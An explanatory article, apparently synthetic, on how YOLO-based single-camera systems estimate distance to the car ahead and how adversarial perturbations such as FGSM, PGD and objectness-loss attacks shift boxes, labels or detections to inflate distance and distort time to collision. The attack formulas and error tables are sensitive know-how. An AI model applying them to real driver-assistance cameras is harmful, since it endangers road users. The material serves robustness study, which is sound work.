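# Adversarial attacks on YOLO-based distance estimation to the vehicle ahead

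## How does a camera system using YOLO estimate the distance to the car ahead?

Many cars can keep to a speed set by the driver and slow down when the vehicle in front does. To do this, the car carrying the system (the ego vehicle) must find the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane (the lead vehicle) and estimate the gap between them in metres (the relative distance). Radar and lidar, a laser range sensor, measure this gap directly. A single camera produces only a flat image, so software must estimate the distance from it. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to that image, computed to make the software miss the lead vehicle or misjudge its distance.

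Two functions use the distance estimate. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts the car's speed to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision seems imminent, usually after warning the driver. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua, 2003) described a single-camera ACC system that ran on a test vehicle. The part of such systems that finds the vehicle in the image is now often a neural network from the YOLO family.

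### From one frame to one box

YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once": the network finds and labels all objects in an image in a single pass. YOLOv3, the version behind several of the systems below, lays three grids of different fineness over the image. Each grid cell handles the objects whose centre falls inside it and puts out three candidates, each of which starts from a typical box shape (an anchor) taken from the training data. As *Dist-YOLO* (2022) sets out, every candidate is a short list of numbers:

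p = (x, y, w, h, c₁ … cₙ, o)

Here x and y give the centre of the bounding box, the rectangle around the object, and w and h give the box's width and height. The values c₁ to cₙ are confidences for n classes such as car, truck or pedestrian. The last value, o, is the objectness, a score for whether the box contains any object. Some later versions have no separate objectness and rely on the class confidences.

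The grids produce thousands of candidate boxes for a scene with perhaps five vehicles. Software first discards those with a low score. It then removes duplicates, which arise because neighbouring cells often put a box around the same car. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover.

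The remaining boxes include parked cars, oncoming traffic and vehicles in other lanes. The system then compares the boxes with the ego lane, which it identifies from the lane markings or its planned path, and picks the nearest vehicle in that lane. That vehicle's box has a position and a size in pixels, but no distance. Engineers have four main ways to estimate the distance in metres.

### Distance from a known width or height

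A camera behaves roughly like a pinhole: an object at twice the distance appears half as wide. Let W be the real width of the lead vehicle in metres, w the width of its box in pixels, and f the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. Similar triangles then give the distance Z:

Z = fW / w

The system can estimate the distance to the car ahead as fW/w, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the car's real width and w is the width of its bounding box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide whose box is 60 pixels wide is 30 metres away. At 60 metres, its box would be 30 pixels wide. The same formula works with the real height H and the box height h. Calibration supplies f and YOLO supplies w or h, but the car's real size is harder to obtain because the box alone doesn't reveal it.

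The size of the car ahead is actually known in a race where every team runs the same model. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (Saba, Adetunji et al., 2024) describes software built for a driverless car in such a competition. The team trained YOLOv5 on hand-labelled pictures of that car and computed distance from its known height. The estimates were accurate at medium range, with an error that grew in proportion to the distance. The team still used them beyond 100 metres, reasoning that lidar did not reach that far with comparable resolution and that a rough estimate was better than none. The method also depends on calibration. After a crash shortly before one event, the team had no time to recalibrate the sensors, so it switched the camera detector off.

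Public roads carry vehicles of many sizes, so some systems choose W by class label. Shen, Li and Mu (2023), in *Multi-strategy Collaborative Optimized YOLOv5s and its Application in Distance Estimation*, assign one preset width to each of six classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck. Their printed final formula, Z = fw/W, inverts the ratio, so a vehicle that looks larger would be estimated as farther away. The similar-triangle equation they start from is correct and gives Z = fW/w. They show example images but report no errors against measured distances, so the paper documents the method but not its accuracy.

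Because the system chooses the width based on the label, the distance estimate depends on the label as well as the box. Suppose the preset widths were 1.8 metres for a car and 2.5 metres for a truck. For the same 60-pixel box from the example, the system would estimate that the vehicle was 30 metres away if the label were "car" and almost 42 metres away if it were "truck".

Width is also unreliable when a car stands at an angle to the camera, because part of its side shows and the box widens while the distance stays the same. *DECADE* (Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique, 2024) examined about 40,000 labelled boxes in KITTI, a public collection of street images with measured distances, and found that height was steadier than width. It also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network. The network's inputs are the class, the box's width, height, diagonal and centre, and an orientation angle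 that a second network estimates from the image inside the box.

This network's distance estimates were off by 1.36 metres on average when the boxes were perfectly drawn. The mean error rose to 1.62 metres with boxes from the smallest YOLOv8 model, then fell to 1.38 metres, or 7.3% of the true distance, after further training on YOLOv8's boxes. Part of the error therefore comes from the detector. A distance network can adapt to a detector's ordinary mistakes, but only to the kinds that occur in its training data.

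### Distance from the point where the tyres meet the road

The second approach needs no vehicle size. On a flat road, the closer a point on the surface is, the lower it appears in the image. If the camera sits at height C above the road, and the bottom of the lead vehicle appears y pixels below the horizon, then

Z = fC / y

A YOLO system uses the lower edge of the bounding box as the line where the vehicle's tyres touch the road. If the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle whose tyres touch the road 40 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away.

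Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the camera supplier Mobileye, name three main sources of error: a misplaced bottom edge, a misplaced horizon, and a road that is not flat. Braking pitches the car forward, which shifts the horizon in the image, and the geometry no longer holds on a crest or dip. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Object-Specific Distance From a Monocular Image* that the method gives reasonable distances for objects that are close and straight ahead, but performs poorly on curves and beyond about 40 metres.

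A system can reduce some of these errors by using other features in the image, such as lane markings. In *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry*, Ali and colleagues (2020) locate the horizon from the lane boundaries and derive the camera height from a known lane width. Their method therefore relies on an assumption about the road markings instead of one about the camera.

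The road-contact formula can also supply the missing width in the pinhole formula. If Z is known from the tyres, the vehicle's real width is W = wZ/f, or wC/y. A single estimate is noisy, but the real width does not change while one drives behind the vehicle, so Stein and colleagues average the estimates over many frames. They then compute each new distance from the averaged width and the current width in pixels. Their application predates YOLO and finds the vehicle by its edges, but the same step would work on YOLO boxes. The real width would then come from measurements over the preceding frames instead of from the class label.

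### Distance as an extra output of the detector

Engineers can train the detector to output the distance directly instead of calculating it from the finished box. *Dist-YOLO* adds one number, the distance d, to each of YOLOv3's candidate detections. The network trains on images labelled with the measured distance of each object, and the training procedure penalises errors in d as well as errors in the box. The network computes the box and the distance from the same internal image features, but it doesn't compute either from the other, so the distance can be wrong even when the box is correct. This cannot happen with the pinhole formula as long as f and W are right.

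On KITTI, the extended detector had a mean absolute distance error of 2.5 metres, or 11%, over a range of 0 to 150 metres. The largest error among some 7,700 detected cars was almost 25 metres, even without an attack. The detector ran at about 45 frames per second, as fast as plain YOLOv3. Detection improved slightly, with mAP50 rising from 74.3 to 76.2. mAP50 is a detection score that counts a box as correct when its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

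The researchers also tried a version with a separate distance output for each class. Its mean error for cars was 10.7 metres, compared with 2.5 metres for the version with one shared output. In the shared-output version, the class label is not used directly to calculate the distance, unlike in Shen and colleagues' scheme.

*Dist-YOLO* also concludes that size alone cannot give a precise distance, because the correlation between a car's height in the image and its distance was −0.74. But this figure understates how closely the two are related, because a correlation coefficient measures only how well a straight line fits. Under the pinhole formula, height falls along a curve as distance grows, so even perfect data would fall short of −1. Shahzad and colleagues later reported smaller errors on KITTI with a network that works mainly from box measurements. The two results are not quite comparable,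 since one test set had 2,240 images and the other 782, but they give no reason to think that box-based methods are inherently worse.

*YOLO MDE* also adds a single depth channel to a detector. Yu and Oh (2021), in *Anchor Distance for 3D Multi-Object Distance Estimation from 2D Single Shot*, start from YOLOv2 and assign each of its predictors to a range of distances instead of a typical box size. A predictor with reference distance a outputs a correction t, and the estimate is a·exp(t). Zhu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and feed its boxes to a second network, which estimates distance from the image features inside each box.

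These methods all work only to the extent that their training data resemble the road the car later drives on. They also depend on the camera, because a lens with a different focal length would change how large objects appear in the image. Randomly enlarging and shrinking training images, a standard technique, has a similar effect, so *Dist-YOLO* limits it because it can cause errors in the network's estimates.

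### Distance from a separate depth network

The fourth option is to run a second network beside YOLO that estimates a depth for every pixel of the image. The system lays YOLO's box over this depth map and takes a typical value from inside it. *Absolute distance prediction based on deep learning object detection* (Masoumian, Marei and colleagues, 2021) uses the median of all depths inside the box. Its depth network returns only relative values, which are converted into metres using a curve fitted to ten images with known distances.

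The reported accuracy is 96% on 100 pictures from a camera on a fixed stand, where an estimate counts as correct if it lies within 0.2 metres of the true distance. Four of the nine published examples miss by more than that. In the worst of them, a car at 53.9 metres was estimated to be at 53.2. Even that would be an excellent result on the road, but a fixed camera in front of stationary objects is a far easier test than traffic.

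The method needs a depth map that is correct in metres and a box filled mostly by the lead vehicle, but it doesn't need the vehicle's size, a flat road or a class label. Yu and Oh point out that the median becomes unreliable when something hides much of the object, because many pixels in the box then belong to something else. The method also takes more computing power, because a depth network has to process every pixel, whereas the network of Shahzad and colleagues processes only the few boxes that YOLO has already found. Shahzad and colleagues therefore consider pixel-by-pixel depth impractical on a phone.

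These studies do not all define distance the same way. Stein and colleagues measure from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the lead vehicle, which is the gap that matters for a collision. Zhu and colleagues take their true distances from laser points near the closest part of the object. A camera behind the windscreen is a metre or two behind the front bumper, so the software has to subtract that length from the camera's distance to the lead vehicle to get the gap.

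### Tracking, closing speed and the controllers

Distances computed frame by frame fluctuate. *Estimation of Closest In-Path Vehicle (CIPV) by Low-Channel LiDAR and Camera Sensor* (2021) describes a system that computes distance from the height of a YOLOv3 box whenever the box is labeled as a vehicle. The estimate fluctuated severely because YOLOv3 did not detect the vehicle continuously. A tracker addresses this by linking each vehicle's detections across successive frames into one history.

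Most trackers use a Kalman filter or a variant of it. The filter predicts the vehicle's current position from its last known position and speed, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and calculates an estimate between the two. Saba and colleagues discard low-confidence detections, match each remaining one to the nearest existing track, and open a new track only after two detections in a row. They delete a track after five seconds without a match. *A Framework for 3D Tracking of Frontal Dynamic Objects in Autonomous Cars* (Lotfi and Taghirad, 2021) combines YOLOv3 with an image tracker and a nonlinear filter to follow vehicles up to 80 metres away, and checks the results against radar. These filters suppress brief jumps, but an error in the same direction over many frames still affects the estimate after some delay.

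The tracker also yields the closing speed, which is the ego speed minus the lead speed and is positive when the gap is shrinking. Two further quantities follow from it:

- Headway time is the relative distance divided by the ego speed.
- Time to collision is the relative distance divided by the closing speed.

If an ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, the closing speed is 5 metres per second. The headway time is 1.5 seconds and the time to collision is 9 seconds.

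Time to collision can be calculated without knowing the distance in metres. If the box is w pixels wide and grows at w′ pixels per second, the pinhole formula gives a time to collision of w/w′, because the focal length and the real width cancel out. In the example, a car 1.8 metres wide has a box of 40 pixels that grows by about 4.4 pixels per second, which again gives 9 seconds. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, similarly compute the time to collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. In such a system, a wrong preset width would make the distance estimate wrong but would not affect the time to collision.

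In a typical ACC system, as described in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a planner then uses the relative distance and speed to calculate several possible speed plans for the next moments. The system selects the plan with the lowest speed and risk, and a controller turns it into throttle or brake commands. The car moves, the camera records a new image, and the cycle repeats. AEB runs in parallel and uses the same estimates, though most implementations combine the camera with radar. The driver remains responsible and must supervise the car at all times.

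### Supercombo has no YOLO box

Much of the research on attacks against distance estimation concerns Openpilot, which is built differently from a YOLO-based system. Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners add to ordinary cars with extra hardware. In the version that Zhou and colleagues studied, a single network called Supercombo takes in the camera image and some information about the car's state and local traffic conventions. It outputs 6,472 numbers that describe the lane lines, the lead vehicles and the car's own motion. These numbers include the distance to the lead vehicle.

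This design is called end-to-end because a single network estimates the distance directly from the image. It does not output labelled boxes for a later step to choose from, and it does not use a preset vehicle width or the row of pixels where the tyres touch the road. Openpilot can combine Supercombo's output with radar, but the standard simulator has no radar, so the distance estimate in simulated tests comes from the camera alone.

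YOLO systems with a trained distance output are the most similar to Supercombo, because both estimate distance directly from image features. YOLO systems that use the pinhole formula are the least similar, because an attacker can change their distance estimate only through the bounding box or the class label. Researchers have mostly scored attacks on YOLO by how many objects the detector still finds, while most of the published distance errors in metres come from Supercombo. Those errors show what can happen to a camera-based distance estimate, but they don't measure how large the error would be in a YOLO system.

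### What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model's output wrong. In the simplest form, the attacker changes each pixel by no more than a small fixed limit, so that a person notices little or nothing. An adversarial patch is confined to one region of the image but can usually be conspicuous there. The attacker can add the patch directly to the image data or put it on a physical surface that the camera films.

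Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and all its parameters and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must either try inputs and observe the results, or compute the perturbation on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the ACC system, which is realistic for openpilot because anyone can read its source code.

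## How many metres does a small error in the box cost?

When an attack shifts an edge of the box, the error in metres depends on how sensitive the distance formula is to that shift. The same shift causes the same error whether it comes from an attack or from ordinary detector noise.

The signed distance error is the estimated distance minus the true distance. A positive error means the lead vehicle seems farther away than it is. This is the dangerous direction, because the ego vehicle may brake too late.

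### One pixel in the width

In the pinhole formula, Z = fW/w, the distance is inversely proportional to the box width w. If the detector draws the box δ pixels too narrow, the estimate becomes fW/(w − δ). Subtracting the true distance leaves an error of

ΔZ = Zδ / (w − δ)

For small δ this is close to Z²δ/(fW), because w equals fW/Z. A car farther away has a smaller box, so one pixel is a larger percentage of its width, and each percent of a longer distance is more metres. At twice the distance, a one-pixel error therefore changes the estimate by roughly four times as many metres.

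With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.8 metres wide, a box one pixel too narrow adds 0.22 metres to the estimated distance when the car is 20 metres away, 0.91 metres at 40 and 3.7 metres at 80.

A box that is too wide makes the distance estimate too short, but the error is smaller than for a box that is too narrow by the same number of pixels. The difference hardly matters for one pixel, but it grows with the size of the change. At 30 metres, the same car has a box 60 pixels wide. Narrowing the box by 20 pixels adds 15 metres to the estimate, while widening it by 20 pixels subtracts only 7.5 metres.

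*Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, gives the same square law for single-camera systems that rely on a known width or a flat road. It recommends a long focal length and the largest possible reference object. Doubling f halves the distance error caused by a one-pixel error, but narrows the view. If a detector shrinks the camera image to half its resolution before processing it, f is also halved, and a one-pixel error in the smaller image causes twice the distance error.

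Choosing a large object conflicts with choosing one whose size is certain. Reddy and Liu (2026) point out in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* that vehicle widths differ by more than 400 millimetres between a compact car and a full-size SUV, whereas every standard US licence plate is 305 millimetres wide. But with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a plate 40 metres away is less than 8 pixels wide in the image. Measuring it one pixel too narrow would add 6 metres to the estimated distance, compared with 0.91 metres for the whole car.

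### One pixel at the tyres

The road-contact formula, Z = fC/y, has the same form as the width formula, but uses the camera height C instead of the vehicle width and the distance y between the horizon and the tyres instead of the box width. If the lower edge of the box is one pixel too high, y is one pixel too small. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, this adds 0.29 metres to the estimate at 20 metres, 1.2 at 40 and 4.8 at 80. A one-pixel error adds more here than in the width formula because the camera height is less than the car's width of 1.8 metres.

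| True distance | Box width | Error if one pixel too narrow | Tyres below horizon | Error if one pixel too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 90 px | +0.22 m | 70 px | +0.29 m |
| 40 m | 45 px | +0.91 m | 35 px | +1.2 m |
| 80 m | 22.5 px | +3.7 m | 17.5 px | +4.8 m |

*Forward Vehicle Collision Warning Based on Quick Camera Calibration* (2019) describes the same effect with an ordinary dashboard camera mounted 122.5 centimetres above the road. One pixel covers a few centimetres of road near the car but may cover several metres far ahead.

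Besides the lower edge of the box, y depends on where the software places the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tilting the camera by 0.06 degrees shifts the image by one pixel. Reddy and Liu write that a pitch of 2 degrees causes errors of more than 10%, but the error can be much larger. If the nose of the car dips by 2 degrees, the image shifts by about 35 pixels. Unless the software corrects for this, tyres 20 metres away appear 35 pixels below the assumed horizon instead of 70, and the estimate doubles to 40 metres. At a true distance of 40 metres, the tyres would lie on the assumed horizon and the formula would return an infinite distance. Braking dips the nose, so the software overestimates the distance just when the gap is likely to be shrinking.

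In their patent application, Stein and colleagues therefore combine horizon estimates from the original calibration, the point where the lane markings converge, the motion of points on the road and a measurement of the pitch. A large jump in the horizon can indicate a bumpy road, and the system then lowers its confidence in y. The width of the box barely changes when the camera tilts by a degree or two, so the pinhole formula is largely unaffected.

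### A fixed number of pixels or a fixed percentage

Saba and colleagues report that their racing system's error grows in proportion to the distance, while in the survey the error grows with the square of the distance. Both can be right because each relationship applies to a different kind of box error.

If every box is 5% too narrow, every distance comes out about 5.3% too long. That is 1.1 metres at 20 metres, 2.1 at 40 and 4.2 at 80, so the error doubles when the distance doubles. The same 5% is 4.5 pixels for a car at 20 metres but only about one pixel at 80. A box that is one pixel too narrow therefore adds only about 0.2 metres to the estimate at 20 metres, but about 4 metres at 80.

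Detectors make both fixed and proportional errors in the width of a box. Image resolution limits how precisely they can locate an edge, which gives a roughly fixed error in pixels. But YOLOv3 computes the width by multiplying an anchor's width by exp(t), where t is a network output, so a given error in t changes the width of any box by the same percentage. An attack that shifts t could therefore add many metres to the estimated distance of even a nearby car.

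A wrong preset width also causes a percentage error in the distance. A system that assumes 1.8 metres will place a car 1.6 metres wide 12.5% too far away, at 45 metres instead of 40. If the preset width were correct, the detector would have to draw the box of a 1.8-metre-wide car 5 pixels too narrow to cause the same error at 40 metres.

### Errors without an attack

In 2003, Stein and colleagues calculated how imaging geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing-speed estimates in their single-camera adaptive cruise control. According to *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a short technical summary, their distance error was about 10% at 90 metres and 5% at 44 metres. These errors equal 9 and 2.2 metres, so the error roughly quadruples when the distance doubles. A one-pixel error would explain both figures if the camera were 1.2 metres above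 the road and had a focal length of 750 pixels.

Lotfi and Taghirad checked their combination of YOLOv3, road contact and filtering against radar. The error stayed below 3% at distances under 50 metres and rose to 5%, or 3.5 metres, at 70 metres. With the example camera, placing the lower edge of the box one pixel too high would cause an error of about the same size. The result is encouraging but rests on a single video of 34 frames, in which one car weaves towards the camera. They had also used radar readings of a car making a sweeping movement to fit the curve that converts box position into distance.

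Larger tests show larger errors. The KITTI averages from the previous section were 7.3% for *DECADE* and 11% for *Dist-YOLO*, which would be about 3 and 4.4 metres at 40 metres. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) cites errors of 10 to 16% for systems that estimate highway distances from boxes without calibrating the camera. The study is about cars overtaking a bicycle, and its own average error of 13 to 14 centimetres is for sideways gaps of less than 2.5 metres.

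Some very small published errors come from tests that were unlikely to reveal large ones. *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019) reports an average error of 13 centimetres for stationary vehicles at known positions, and errors of 2 to 45 centimetres while driving 10 to 15 metres behind other cars. Without an independent measurement of the true distance in the driving test, the researchers approximated it from the vehicle's width in the image, so a box of the wrong width would have distorted both the reference distance and the estimate.

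It is therefore reasonable to expect a YOLO system in traffic to be off by several percent, and by more for distant or unusual vehicles. An attack that added 2 metres at 40 metres would be hard to tell from ordinary noise in any one frame. It would differ from noise if it pushed the estimate in the same direction in every frame. A wrong preset width also does this, without any attacker.

### Headway time and time to collision

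The controllers respond to both the distance and its rate of change, so two errors of equal size can have opposite effects. If the lead vehicle is 30 metres ahead and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the true time to collision is 3 seconds. If the system estimates the distance as 45 metres at that moment, it may or may not also misjudge the time to collision, depending on how the error then changes.

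Let the estimate be k times the true distance Z, and let v be the true closing speed. If k changes at a rate of k′ per second, the estimated closing speed is

v_est = kv − k′Z

If k is constant, the second term disappears. Distance and closing speed are then wrong by the same factor, which cancels when the system divides one by the other, so the time to collision stays correct. In the example, k is 1.5, and the system divides 45 metres by 15 metres per second and still gets 3 seconds. The factor cancels only if both values come from the same distorted distance. If radar supplied the correct closing speed of 10 metres per second, the result would be 4.5 seconds.

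Headway time offers no such protection. The ego speed comes from the car's own sensors and is correct, so the estimated headway rises by the factor k along with the distance. If k is 1.5, an ACC system set to keep 1.5 seconds behind the lead vehicle would settle at a true headway of 1 second.

A constant scale error may be impossible to detect from the images alone. *DMODE* (Agand, Chang and Chen, 2022) calculates distance without knowing the object's size, using its height in three frames and the camera's movement between them. When the object moves at constant speed, the calculation works only if the camera's speed changes. If both speeds are constant, a nearer car closing slowly and a larger, more distant car closing faster can produce the same sequence of boxes.

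Adding a constant 15 metres to every distance estimate, by contrast, leaves the estimated closing speed at 10 metres per second but raises the estimated time to collision from 3 to 4.5 seconds. The estimate remains 1.5 seconds too long as the gap shrinks. According to Reddy and Liu, US performance standards require a forward collision warning by the time 2.4 seconds remain before collision. With this offset, the system would reach that threshold when only 9 metres and 0.9 seconds remained.

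Such a delay is substantial. Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study estimating that an extra half-second of warning could prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions. Naturally occurring offsets are much smaller. If the software mistakes the edge of a shadow for the bottom of the car and the sun is at 45 degrees, the distance is wrong by the height of the underbody, which they put at 30 to 40 centimetres. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that changes the time to collision by no more than 0.04 seconds.

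If the detector always draws the box too narrow by the same number of pixels, the lead vehicle seems farther away than it is, but the collision seems sooner. At 30 metres the true box is 60 pixels wide and grows by 20 pixels per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. A box drawn 20 pixels too narrow is 40 pixels wide but grows at the same rate, which gives 2 seconds. The distance error shrinks as the car approaches, so the estimated distance falls faster than the true distance. A warning based on time to collision would come early, even while ACC allowed too small a gap.

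The worst case is a scale error that grows during the approach. If k is 1 and rises by one third per second, the estimated closing speed is 10 − 30/3, which is zero. The estimated distance is still correct at that instant, but the gap appears constant and the estimated time to collision is infinite.

| Error at a true gap of 30 m | Estimated distance | Estimated closing speed | Estimated time to collision |
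|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3 s |
| Constant scale, k = 1.5 | 45 m | 15 m/s | 3 s |
| Constant offset of 15 m | 45 m | 10 m/s | 4.5 s |
| Box always 20 px too narrow | 45 m | 22.5 m/s | 2 s |
| Scale rising from 1 by ⅓ per second | 30 m | 0 m/s | infinite |

A steady rise in k doesn't hide the approach for long. One second later, the true gap is 20 metres and k is 1.33. The system estimates a gap of 26.7 metres and a closing speed of 6.7 metres per second, which gives 4 seconds to collision instead of the true 2. k would have to reach 1.5 after one second and 3 after two to conceal the approach completely, keeping the box 60 pixels wide while the car's real image grew to 90 and then 180 pixels. Dagan and colleagues calculate the time to collision directly from the growth of the box, but that gives no protection here because the box doesn't grow.

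### Noise from frame to frame

Even without an attack, the growth of a box is harder to measure than its size. In the previous section's example, a car 45 metres ahead with a closing speed of 5 metres per second has a box 40 pixels wide that grows by about 4.4 pixels per second. Between two images a tenth of a second apart, it grows by less than half a pixel. A random error of one pixel can then make the car seem to be moving away, or to be less than 3 seconds from a collision when the true time is 9 seconds. If the growth is measured over a full second, the same error gives estimates between about 7 and 12 seconds.

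Agand and colleagues therefore use frames spread over one second. They also found that even KITTI's reference boxes often change size in a way that doesn't match the change in distance, so better detection alone would not remove the noise.

Filters reduce it by giving uncertain measurements less weight. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, use a Kalman filter whose assumed measurement noise grows with distance, because a one-pixel error changes the estimate by more metres when the vehicle is farther away. Stein and colleagues average the vehicle's real width with a filter that adapts quickly at first but allows only very slow changes after a few seconds. Any width error that remains by then therefore acts almost like a constant k.

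That filter doesn't smooth the width of the box in the current frame. If the box suddenly narrows from 60 to 40 pixels, the estimate jumps from 30 to 45 metres, however long the system has followed the car.

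## What do adversarial perturbations change in YOLO's output?

An adversarial perturbation can move or resize the box around the lead vehicle, change its label, make the detection disappear, or create a box where there is no vehicle. The result depends largely on which part of the detector's loss the attacker raises.

### How an attack uses the gradient

The loss measures how far a detector's output is from the correct boxes and labels. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each network parameter changed slightly, and training uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker with a copy of the trained network keeps the parameters fixed, calculates the gradient for the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

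The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same amount ε, the attack's budget, in the direction that raises the loss. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 levels is about 3% of the range, a change people rarely notice.

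Small changes to the pixel values have a large effect because they all push the loss in the same direction. If each value changes by ε, the loss rises, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to those values. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 1.2 million values, so many small increases add up.

The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from the original, because the slopes change too. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

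xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and the projection P clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. A single step of size ε is the same as FGSM.

Both formulas push the output away from the correct answer but not toward any particular wrong one. An attacker who wants a specific error, such as a smaller box, can instead calculate the loss against that false answer and lower it, which changes the plus sign in each formula to a minus.

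### The three losses

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, divide the loss of YOLOv4 into three parts:

L = L_loc + L_cls + L_obj

The localization loss compares the predicted box with the true one:

L_loc = 1 − IoU + ρ²/c² + βv

Here, ρ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and c is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both. The term v measures how much their aspect ratios differ, and β is its weight. Raising this loss moves, resizes or distorts the box. The loss can rise whether the box shrinks or grows, so the lead vehicle may seem farther away or nearer.

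The classification loss applies to candidates that cover a real object. It is high when confidence in the correct class is low or confidence in a wrong class is high. A perturbation that raises this loss can make YOLO label a car as a truck. It can also remove the detection, because YOLOv4 multiplies objectness by class confidence to get the final score and discards candidates whose score is too low.

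For a candidate with objectness o, the objectness loss is −log(o) if the candidate contains an object and −log(1 − o), usually with a smaller weight, if it doesn't. A perturbation that raises this loss pushes o towards 0 on the lead vehicle, so its box disappears, and towards 1 on empty road, so false boxes appear.

An attack on the scores can also change the size of the final box. If the attack lowers the score of the best-fitting candidate box, a worse-fitting one may survive non-maximum suppression instead. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, observed this with pedestrians, where the remaining box sometimes covered only the upper body.

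### From the output to the distance

How much each change matters depends on how the system calculates distance. In the earlier example, the car is 30 metres ahead, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.2 metres above the road. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, its box is 60 pixels wide and 50 high, and its tyres are 40 pixels below the horizon.

| Change in the output | IoU with the true box | Distance from box width | Distance from tyres |
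|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 m | 30 m |
| Box shifts sideways by a third of its width | 0.5 | 30 m | 30 m |
| Box shrinks around its centre | 0.5 | 42 m | 37 m |
| Box covers only the upper half of the car | 0.5 | 30 m | 80 m |
| Label changes from car to truck | 1 | 42 m | 30 m |
| Detection disappears and the next vehicle is 60 m ahead | – | 60 m | 60 m |

Three of these boxes have the same IoU of 0.5, but their distance errors range from zero to 50 metres. If the box grew around its centre instead of shrinking, the distance estimated from its width would be 21 metres at an IoU of 0.5, and the ego vehicle would leave too large a gap.

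A system that takes distance from a separate depth map is less sensitive to box size, because a smaller box on the same car still covers pixels at about the same depth. If the detector is trained to output distance itself, an attacker could target the distance term in its loss without moving the box.

In a system with a preset width for each label, a wrong label can make the distance estimate too high or too low. If the preset width for a motorcycle were 0.8 metres, a car 30 metres away that was labelled as a motorcycle would seem to be 13 metres away. If the new label isn't a vehicle at all, the system may exclude the object when it picks the lead vehicle, which has the same effect as a missing detection.

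When the detection disappears, the tracker continues the vehicle's track for a short time. Once the track ends, the system picks the nearest remaining vehicle in the lane. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second, the lead vehicle is 30 metres ahead at 25 metres per second, and another vehicle is 60 metres ahead at 30 metres per second. The gap the system uses would rise from 30 to 60 metres, and the closing speed would fall from 5 metres per second to zero.

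Both new values would be correct for the farther vehicle, so checking its box would not reveal the mistake. Relative to the true distance to the lead vehicle, the signed distance error is +30 metres. This error requires the farther vehicle to be visible to the camera past the lead vehicle, for instance because the farther vehicle is taller or the road curves. If no other vehicle is visible, the system detects no lead vehicle, and ACC returns to the speed set by the driver.

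A sideways shift could also make the system pick the wrong vehicle, but only if it is large. The 20-pixel shift in the table equals 0.6 metres at that distance. A 3.6-metre lane spans 120 pixels there, so a car near the middle would still appear to be in the lane. False boxes matter when they appear in the ego lane, closer than the real lead vehicle, because the system would then underestimate the gap and might brake unnecessarily.

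### Objectness attacks on YOLOv4

Earlier attacks on detectors mostly used the classification loss, the localization loss or both. In 2022, Choi and Tian compared these with attacks on objectness. They trained YOLOv4 on KITTI and on COCO_traffic, a selection of road-related classes from a general photo collection, then ran white-box attacks with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. PGD took ten steps of one level each.

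Without an attack, the detector's mAP50 was 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on COCO_traffic. The table shows how many points it lost at a budget of 8.

| Loss attacked | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 10.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Classification | 9.7 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Objectness | 27.3 | 55.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 |
| All three together | 22.0 | 55.5 | 12.3 | 46.9 |

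The objectness attack did the most damage on both datasets, and adding the other two losses made it slightly weaker. PGD on objectness lowered the KITTI score by 42.6 points with a budget of only 2 levels, more than FGSM did with 8. For the localization and classification attacks, ten steps were hardly better than one. Choi and Tian call the objectness attack 45.17% more effective on KITTI, but this figure is the percentage-point difference between the objectness and localization results under PGD.

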